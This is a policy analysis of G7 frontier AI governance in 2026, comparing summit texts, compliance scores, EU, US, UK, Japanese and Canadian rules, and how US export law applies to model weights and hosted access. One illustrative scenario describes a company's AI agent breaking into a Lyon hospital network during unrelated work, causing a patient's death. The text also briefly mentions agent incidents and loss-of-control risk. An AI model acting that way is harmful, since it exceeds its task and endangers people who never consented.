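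The G7 leaders asked only for further discussion of how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, and set no date for a report. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) made this sound firmer by reporting that officials would be tasked with assessing these effects. An assessment normally produces findings that others can read and criticise. The leaders also discussed access to American models but issued no joint declaration on it.

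Five days after the American order, the leaders called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions". The call appears in a paragraph about energy, fertiliser and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so it is hard to read as a promise about AI models. A European diplomat could still quote it in a later dispute.

In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) described a much larger agreement at Evian, writing that the leaders had unanimously agreed to "common standards in assessments methodologies of artificial intelligence models and algorithmic systems". Read alone, this would mean that the G7 had accepted the principle of testing frontier models in the same way, which is close to what supporters of common standards want.

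The words come from a different document, the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026). Bitter leaves out the purpose that follows them, "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The common standards would therefore help researchers test, for example, whether a chatbot encourages self-harm in teenagers, but would not cover a model's ability to hack a bank.

Even on minors, the leaders promised less than the quotation implies. They gave the opinion that scientific knowledge and policymaking benefit from common standards, and two sentences later promised only to work with others to support such research and evaluations.

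Bitter argues that the Evian summit made up in substance for its smaller share of digital commitments. His other grounds include the first working session between G7 leaders and the heads of leading AI companies. But without the phrase on common standards, the written agreement on frontier models is only the paragraph in the growth statement.

The work on minors is further advanced. The ministers had already agreed on seven principles, covering matters such as age checks, parental controls and safety by design, and the leaders told them to assess progress by the end of 2026. In October France proposed an international platform for research on online risks to young people, and five guest countries joined that discussion. This work may serve as a model for joint AI evaluation, but G7 governments probably find it easier to agree on protecting children than on limiting their most valuable technology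 companies.

### The October statement on frontier models

By the autumn, some members wanted a stronger arrangement. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had reportedly spoken to G7 counterparts about setting up an international AI safety organisation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The digital ministers met online on 20 October, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. Akinai describes the statement using the Japanese government's provisional translation.

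The statement covers risks from the models themselves, through cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. It also covers the misuse of models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The Paris ministers had listed almost all of these risks in May, but not loss of control. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents became public between the two meetings, which may explain the addition.

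The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before and during release, to identify, evaluate and reduce risks. These measures closely follow the first action of the Hiroshima code. Three years after the leaders published the code, their ministers were still discussing what it should mean in practice, though they found that several members' own approaches were converging.

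According to France's account, G7 members also need to coordinate how they understand, identify and share information about risks and incidents. They could draw on the OECD, the network of evaluation bodies, the Hiroshima reporting framework and standards organisations such as ISO and IEC. Akinai argues that relying on existing bodies suits Japan because it already runs much of the Hiroshima Process, whereas a new institution would start a contest over who designs and leads it.

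The G7's existing work on the subject is spread over four channels, which France listed in a footnote.

| Channel | Members or place in the G7 |
|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Supports the digital ministers |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities |
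| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Part of the foreign ministers' track under France |

Suppose a new model can break into payment systems. Central banks would take the problem to the Cyber Expert Group, and security agencies would take it to the Cybersecurity Working Group. Digital ministries would deal with the developer, and diplomats with its home government. Each of these bodies might learn something the others needed.

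The ministers therefore considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the relevant tracks, including during serious, fast-moving developments, but they did not set it up. According to Akinai, it was one of several options members could consider. The group might have been useful in June, because none of the four channels specialises in export controls. But it would still have worked by consensus, so the allies could have complained there but would have had no power to reverse the order.

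The October text is also weaker evidence than the Paris declaration of what the United States accepts. The Americans took part in the meeting, but the text is a chair's statement.

G7 members have made firmer promises on other issues than on AI. At Evian, the leaders aimed to cut their dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths and permanent magnets to below 60 percent by 2030. In November, the G7 foreign ministers in Paris "decided to step up" their financial and material support for Ukraine's energy system. Neither the Paris nor the Evian texts include a comparable target for frontier AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) was released while the foreign ministers were meeting, but it is not a G7 text.

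### What the compliance scores measure

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores what leaders wrote at a summit and, separately, whether governments later kept a promise.

*2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met*, edited by van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), grades the leaders' texts from Evian against goals that analysts wrote for each subject before the summit. The analysts based the goals on France's agenda and earlier G7 priorities, then looked for matching passages in the texts after the summit. The digital economy received 72%, the average of five grades.

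| Goal for the digital economy | Grade |
|---|---|
| Safe, reliable and human-centred AI | 70% |
| Cooperation on assessing and reducing AI risks | 75% |
| Protection against code-breaking by quantum computers | 80% |
| Reliable and efficient energy for AI | 45% |
| A safer digital space for minors | 90% |

The leaders earned 75% for cooperation on risk assessment mainly by asking officials to discuss AI further. The analysts based the score for safe AI in general on a passage about children's use of chatbots. They found no passage on energy for AI and gave that goal an F, which counts as 45% on their scale. Counting it as zero would lower the average from 72% to 63%.

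Analysts score compliance after governments have had time to act. For each commitment, they give a member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. They average the scores and convert the result to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0% and +1 becomes 100%.

Quite different results can therefore produce the same figure. If four of the eight members (the seven countries and the EU) comply fully and four partly, the average is +0.5, or 75%. It is the same if six comply fully and two do nothing. Kirton's overall figure for AI and quantum commitments, 74%, could result from either pattern. The difference matters for a common safety standard because, if the United States were one of the two members doing nothing, most frontier developers would be outside the standard.

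Vague commitments also get high compliance scores. At Biarritz in 2019, the leaders agreed to "continue to explore ways to advance" their work on AI, including by sharing research results and best practices, a commitment that would have been hard to break. The G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) found that every member had complied and gave each a score of +1, for an average of 100%.

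The Evian requests on frontier models will be almost as easy to meet. If the finance ministers discuss AI again and the Cyber Expert Group circulates some best practices, the members could receive full compliance scores even if no two of them have accepted the same test.

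## How members' own AI rules differ

Only the EU has an AI law that lets a regulator order a frontier model off the market. The United States has voluntary federal arrangements and a few state laws, while the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada rely mostly on cooperation with developers. Much of the paperwork is similar, so one set of documents could serve several governments. The rules differ more on which incidents a developer must report and on who can stop a release.

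### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established (amended text compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). All these companies have documentation and copyright duties, and developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. More than 30 models were above that threshold in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's count, cited by Tech Jack Solutions.

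CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four extra duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against theft and attack. The Act states these duties broadly. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, turns them into steps a company can follow.

Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers that don't sign must prove compliance in another way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. The American developer xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese frontier developer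 is on the list. Meta refused to sign, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025).

The safety chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), requires signatories to decide before release whether a model's risks are acceptable. A developer defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It then adds a safety margin and compares the model with its own criteria. If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until they are acceptable. But even the EU has not set the common limit that harmonisation would require. Each company writes its own criteria, so two signatories could both follow the code and still disagree about whether the same model was safe to release.

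The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines, as Gao (2026) reported on the Chinese business news site Yicai. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says they went to more than 30 recipients on 1 September.

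Ten days later, following the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In November the Commission was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected.

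The Commission may find it hard to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for each model above the threshold. Uuk summarised an open letter objecting that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post.

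The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, until December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices until August 2028. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that it did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. The Act already contained the only long grace period for those duties. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

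France, Germany and Italy add little to these rules for frontier developers, because the Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models. The amendment also gave the AI Office sole oversight of most systems, such as chatbots, that companies build on their own models, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. National authorities oversee some exceptions, mentioned in the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, and most other uses of AI. However, Gao reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

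The three countries do differ in what they have built around the Act:

- Italy passed its own AI law in 2025. It made spreading harmful deepfakes a crime and requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI.
- Germany chose its Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications, as the lead supervisor.
- France planned to divide supervision among existing agencies. It also set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI, which could supply the technical staff that a common testing scheme would need.

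### The United States

Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Instead, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that created a voluntary review. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order had a much longer review period, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

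The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than 20 other groups, from both left and right, wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to know its standards and how it operated. Secrecy is also an obstacle for allies. Japan can't decide whether to trust the American tests, or align its own with them, without knowing what they measure.

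The order does not authorise the government to require a licence for releasing a model. But it leaves existing powers in place, including the export law that the administration used against two models ten days later.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote more bluntly that the government had told the companies to "police yourselves".

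*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each was to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each company writes its own minimum standards. The White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

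Meta and Nvidia signed only the Accord, and Microsoft and Amazon signed only the EU code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed both in full. They build most of the leading models, so they would be the obvious companies to try out a shared set of documents.

Two US states have binding laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as amended after it passed, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

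Federal lawmakers may yet replace this arrangement. Mills reported that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had introduced a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Other proposals would override state AI laws. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would do so temporarily for certain laws, and the administration's proposal would do so without creating a new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. If Congress overrode the state laws, allies would lose the only binding American rules on frontier models that resemble the EU's.

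### The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada

The British government said in 2024 that it would seek legislation for the most powerful models, but it still relies on voluntary testing. Its AI Security Institute evaluates models before and after release. The institute has more technical experience than most similar government bodies, but it cannot block a model's release or require developers to submit a model for testing.

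Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025. The law asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses of AI and give guidance, but it contains no fines. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes advice on testing.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have imposed duties on some AI developers, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. The government has a voluntary code from 2023 for advanced generative AI and its own safety institute. All three countries can still apply general laws, such as those on privacy and fraud, after a model causes harm.

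### The rules side by side

The table covers rules aimed at frontier developers and leaves out export law. Its EU column assumes that the developer has signed the code.

| | EU | US federal | California | New York, from 2027 | UK, Japan and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Hacking ability, by a classified NSA threshold | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Much as in California | No legal threshold |
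| Testing before release | Required | Voluntary government access, up to 30 days | Developer publishes its own risk assessments | Much as in California | Voluntary |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days | None under the order | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Voluntary |
| Outside audit | Outside evaluators, or a justification for having none | Accord signatories hire an auditor | Not required | Not required | Voluntary |
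| Power to stop a release | Yes | None under the order | No | No | No specific power |
| Largest fine | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None specific to frontier models |

California's FLOP threshold is ten times the EU's. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, the pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would fall under the EU's systemic-risk duties but not under California's law. The NSA might or might not cover the same model, because its threshold depends on hacking ability, not training compute.

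Fines differ by much more. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. In California, one violation would cost that company at most $1 million, which it earns in less than half an hour, so the fine alone would hardly deter it.

### One release and one incident

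Suppose an American developer with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with one trillion weights on 30 trillion tokens. That takes 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to pass both thresholds. The company has signed the EU code and takes part in the Hiroshima reporting framework. It releases the model in every G7 country on Monday 1 March 2027, when New York's law is in force. It owes these main documents:

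| Document | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model passes the EU threshold | European Commission | Two weeks after the company knows that it will |
| Model Report, with test results and reasons for release | EU AI Office | 1 March |
| Summary of the training data | The public, under EU law | 1 March |
| Safety framework and transparency report | The public, under both state laws | 1 March |
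| Summary of risks from using models inside the company | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, unless it sets another schedule |
| Answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire | OECD | The next round; voluntary |

The AI Office could accept the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, as late as 22 March, if it thought the company was acting in good faith and the company sent an interim report immediately. The company might also offer early access to the American government and the British institute, but it doesn't have to give either of them a document. It has no obligations to Japan or Canada under a frontier AI law.

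On Monday 10 May the company discovers that one of its agents, while doing unrelated work, has broken into a hospital network in Lyon. A patient whose treatment was delayed has died. The hospital restores its systems the same day.

The code gives the company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death, so a report to the AI Office by 15 May would meet both deadlines. The limit would have been two days if the incident had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. New York's deadline is 13 May and California's is 25 May. California would also expect the company to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if other patients were still in danger. The British, Japanese and Canadian governments would probably learn of the case from the news or from their French colleagues.

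The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

If the agent only copied patient records and nobody was hurt, the EU deadline would still be five days, provided this counts as a serious breach. California would probably receive no report, as with the Hugging Face hack, because its definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury or catastrophic risk. New York would probably not receive one either, since its amended law closely follows California's. A shared form would not help in this case, because two of the three regulators have not asked for the information.

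### What one file could do

In the fatal case, one form would serve the EU, California and New York. The first report under the EU code must cover seven things: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. California requires the date and a plain description, which the EU report already contains, as well as why the event counts as a critical safety incident and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A form with nine fields would cover both, and sending it to all three by 13 May would also meet New York's deadline. This kind of interoperability would require agreement on the form but no change in any of the laws.

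With mutual recognition, the company would report only to the AI Office, and California would treat that as enough. SB 53 already contains a narrow version of this. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then follow the federal rule instead. The law has no equivalent for foreign rules. Similarly, the EU's draft guidance on high-risk AI would spare companies in some sectors most of the AI Act's incident reports if they already report under equivalent rules, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In both cases, one authority would defer to another within the same legal system. California officials would find it harder to defer to the AI Office because they could not make it pass on a report.

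Harmonisation would go further and give every government the same definition and deadline. If they chose the EU's definition and New York's 72 hours, California would have to count many more incidents, the EU would have to shorten its five-day limit, and the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada would need new laws. The benefit would be that every government would hear about the stolen records in the second case.

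The company could save more work on the documents for the release. The EU's Model Report contains the test results, how the company ran the tests, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, any available reports from outside evaluators, and a description of the safeguards. A shorter version could supply most of what the two states want the company to publish, and most of its answers to the Hiroshima questions on risk, security and governance. The company could not use its Hiroshima answers in place of the Model Report, because they may be too general for the AI Office and the code lets a developer refer back only to information it has already given that office.

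Official efforts to align these rules have mostly dealt with vocabulary and categories. In 2024, NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute published comparisons of the American AI risk management framework and Japan's guidelines for business. The EU's draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk systems is meant to align with the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Such comparisons help companies find the relevant paragraph in each text, but they don't require a regulator to accept documents written for another regulator.

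Outside testers might be easier to share. The company could ask the auditor it hired under the White House Accord to do the independent evaluation that the EU code expects. But the code requires evaluators to be financially independent of the developer, and an auditor that earned most of its income from one company might not qualify. The two jobs may also require different skills, since an accountant can check whether a company followed its own controls without being able to test whether a model can design a pathogen.

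A common form cannot remove the differences that national security creates. Under the code, developers give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, except where national security laws require them. If the NSA found that the model in this example was unusually good at attacking power grids, the result might be classified. The company might then have to leave it out of the copy for Brussels, and European officials would lack the finding they most needed.

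### European technical standards

The EU intended technical standards to settle much of the detail of its AI Act. A company that follows a European standard the Commission has accepted is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity.

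The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, prEN 18286, on how a company should manage the quality of its AI systems, became the first draft to reach public consultation. The existing management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was not enough because the Act is about whether a particular product is safe and respects people's rights. CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedures and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were late.

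None of that work was designed for frontier models. The Act lets their developers rely on the code of practice until a suitable European standard exists, but the code is less detailed than a technical standard because each developer still chooses its own tests and limits. If European experts write a standard for these models, they will have to specify these, and they could then offer it to ISO and IEC as the basis for an international standard.

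## How export law applies to an AI model

The United States can require a licence before a developer sends a frontier model's weights to another country, although no federal AI law lets it block the same model's release at home. Its power to require one when a foreigner uses the model over the internet is much less clear. American officials asserted that power in June 2026, when they ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of export law against a particular frontier model.

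### From the statute to a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4801 and following sections) authorises the president to control exports of "items", meaning commodities, software and technology, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The president has delegated this power to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS's rules, the Export Administration Regulations, are in Parts 730 to 774 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

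An exporter works through these rules in four steps:

1. It checks whether the regulations cover the item at all. They cover nearly everything located in the United States, and American products abroad, but leave out published technology and software (§§ 734.3 and 734.7).
2. It looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. Items without an entry go into a residual class called EAR99.
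3. It checks whether that code needs a licence for the destination and, if so, whether an exception applies. EAR99 items need no licence for most countries.
4. It checks the customer and the intended use under Part 744, which can require a licence even for an EAR99 item, for example if the item would help someone build a missile.

A company can export technology or source code (the version of a program that people write and read) without sending it abroad. Releasing it to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency (§ 734.13). For example, an engineer who was born in China and later became a French citizen counts as French. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

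The rules also cover some products made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule (§ 734.9), a foreign-made item can need an American licence if it is the direct product of certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS uses this rule to control advanced chips from factories in Taiwan. Under the *de minimis* rule (§ 734.4), a foreign product can come under American law if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%.

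BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence. This "is informed" letter can be confidential and needs no public rule or comment period. Several sections of Part 744 provide for such letters, and the statute mentions interim controls on emerging technology at 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1). Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 about sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China, and BIS published a general rule that October.

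A company that thinks its letter is unlawful still has good reason to obey it before challenging it. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison (50 U.S.C. 4819), and the statute exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency in court (50 U.S.C. 4821). But a letter does not change what counts as an export, and it can require a licence only for something BIS already has the power to control.

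### The 2025 control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the first general control on model weights in January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added category 4E091 to the control list, where "4" stands for computers and "E" for technology. The category covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure California later used in SB 53.

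BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Other developers can often find a model's architecture and code in public documents, or work them out, for much less than it costs to train new weights. A thief can also copy weights and immediately send them anywhere. BIS saw some risk of theft even when a trusted company in an allied country held the weights, so it required a licence for every destination, with exceptions for certain recipients.

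The control required no licence for open weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, because a foreign buyer who was refused such a model could download a better one. This second exemption would have narrowed the control as open models improved. If officials had measured power by capability, and open models had stayed about four months behind closed ones, as they were in early 2026, the control would have covered each new closed model for only a few months.

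Bureau of Industry and Security officials wrote that the rule also imposed "no new restrictions" on using hosted models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another. A customer in a country that could not receive a model's weights could still have used the model this way.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, so nobody ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091. The category stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

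No general control on weights has replaced it. The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns chips. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the subject as "chips and servers". The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

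### Four cases

In all four cases below, an American developer trained the model, the customer is an ordinary business, and BIS has not sent a letter. The cases use the rules as of December 2026.

If the developer copies its weights to a data centre in Paris to give European users faster answers, that is an export, because the weights have left the United States. But the weights no longer have an entry on the control list and probably belong in EAR99, so the developer can probably send them to France without a licence. If it later moves them from Paris to Tokyo, that is a "reexport", and American law still applies. The regulations exempt technology that stays under strong end-to-end encryption (§ 734.18). This would help a company that stores a backup in Paris, but probably not one that runs the model there, because the chips need to work on decrypted weights.

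In the second case, a user in Paris sends a prompt to a model in Virginia. The weights stay in Virginia, and the user receives only an answer. BIS has generally not treated this kind of service as an export. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. In other opinions, BIS found no export when foreigners used software on an American server, provided they could not download it and did not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

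In a 2016 rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security explained that people do not receive technology just because they could access it, since a "release" has to reveal the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this reasoning to frontier models, because a user who sends prompts never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The first point is correct, but it shows only that a company can export something intangible. A French builder who pays an American engineer to calculate the load on a bridge receives the calculation, and nobody would say that the engineer has exported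 the software used to produce it.

A better argument rests on *distillation*, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If users can extract much of a model's ability this way, access starts to resemble a transfer. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that computers run. Releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from it. The comparison is less useful for the user in Paris, because sending object code abroad is an export. But distillation takes far more queries than an ordinary customer sends, so it would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on all use.

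The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's answer might be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, among other activities. If a model tells a foreign user how to make a controlled missile part, the developer may well have exported that information, just as if an employee had emailed it. The theory is sound for answers like that one, but it would not cover a translation or a holiday plan. To use it, BIS would have to connect the answers to particular controlled items.

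Under the published rules, ordinary access to a hosted model is probably not an export. Freshfields cautions that remote access to controlled technology can be one. But a user in Paris who opens a controlled blueprint stored in Virginia sees the technology on the screen, whereas a user of a hosted model does not see its weights.

The government might also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most American financial sanctions. The Treasury has already used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Harvard Law Review notes that the act bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so the act would be an awkward tool for stopping one model quickly.

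The third case is a French engineer who works in a San Francisco office on a temporary visa. If her job gives her direct access to the weights, her employer has probably released technology to her, which is a deemed export to France. The export needs no licence now, for the same reason that the copy in Paris needs none. If she only sends prompts, the government's position is even weaker than it is for the user in Paris, because nothing crosses a border and the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code.

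Even so, her employer would find it hard to comply with a BIS letter that restricted her access. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies may have to check the internal tools and automated agents that call a model through an API, as well as direct logins. An employer might need to know the nationality of everyone, including contractors, whose coding software sends requests to the model.

Anyone, including someone in Beijing, may download published weights, because published technology and software fall outside the regulations. An "is informed" letter under Part 744 could not restrict those downloads, since its licence requirements apply only to items that the regulations cover. Harvard Law Review suggested that the same exception might plausibly protect Anthropic's hosted models, as software that had spread widely. That argument is less convincing, because the public could use those models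 but nobody outside the company could obtain the weights and pass them on.

### Bills on remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over the user in Paris. The bill's purpose is "to provide for control of remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House of Representatives passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Freshfields reported that the Senate had not voted on its own version by 30 July 2026, but thought the measure might pass as part of the annual defence bill.

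Under the bill, a foreign person has remote access to an item when they use it over a network from somewhere other than its physical location. BIS could restrict this access if use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips, but model weights are also items, so the House wording could cover the user in Paris. It could perhaps also cover the engineer in San Francisco, since the model she uses is in Virginia.

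The Senate version focuses on cloud infrastructure, which might cover rented chips but not a hosted model. The think tank IAPS argued in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version's definition was too narrow and that senators should widen it.

The bill is modest evidence that hosted access is not an export under existing law, since BIS would hardly need a new power if it were. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick acknowledged in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that the 2018 statute does not explicitly address remote access. However, legislators often write a power into law to settle a dispute about whether it already exists.

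In November BIS found a way to restrict remote access to chips without the bill. The chips move from a factory to a data centre, so BIS could require a licence for that shipment and make the licence depend on who would use the chips. The same method would work for weights that a developer sends to Paris, but not for a model that stays in Virginia, because there is no shipment to license.

### Dual-use laws in the other members

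The other G7 members also control dual-use exports, but none of their control lists had an entry for AI model weights as of 2025. The lists do cover some advanced chips and computers. All four jurisdictions in the table can also use "catch-all" rules to control unlisted items in certain circumstances.

| | Main law | When it covers unlisted items | Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country |
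|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Regulation (EU) 2021/821 | Mainly weapons of mass destruction, military use in embargoed countries and surveillance | Generally not an export |
| United Kingdom | Export Control Act 2002 and Export Control Order 2008 | Mainly weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses | Generally not an export |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons | Controlled for non-residents and for residents under strong foreign influence |
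| Canada | Export and Import Permits Act | Mainly weapons of mass destruction | Generally not an export |

These laws could stop some model exports. If the French government learned that a buyer wanted a developer's weights for a missile programme, it could tell the developer that the export needed a licence, much as BIS does with its letters. An ordinary sale to a bank in Toronto would be harder to stop, because no catch-all rule obviously applies.

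A government could change that by adding model weights to its export control list. Under Article 9 of the EU regulation, a member state may control unlisted items for reasons of public security, and other member states may then apply its list to exports from their own territory. British, Japanese and Canadian ministers can amend their lists without a new act of parliament. Any of these changes would take longer than sending a letter to one company, and would be public.

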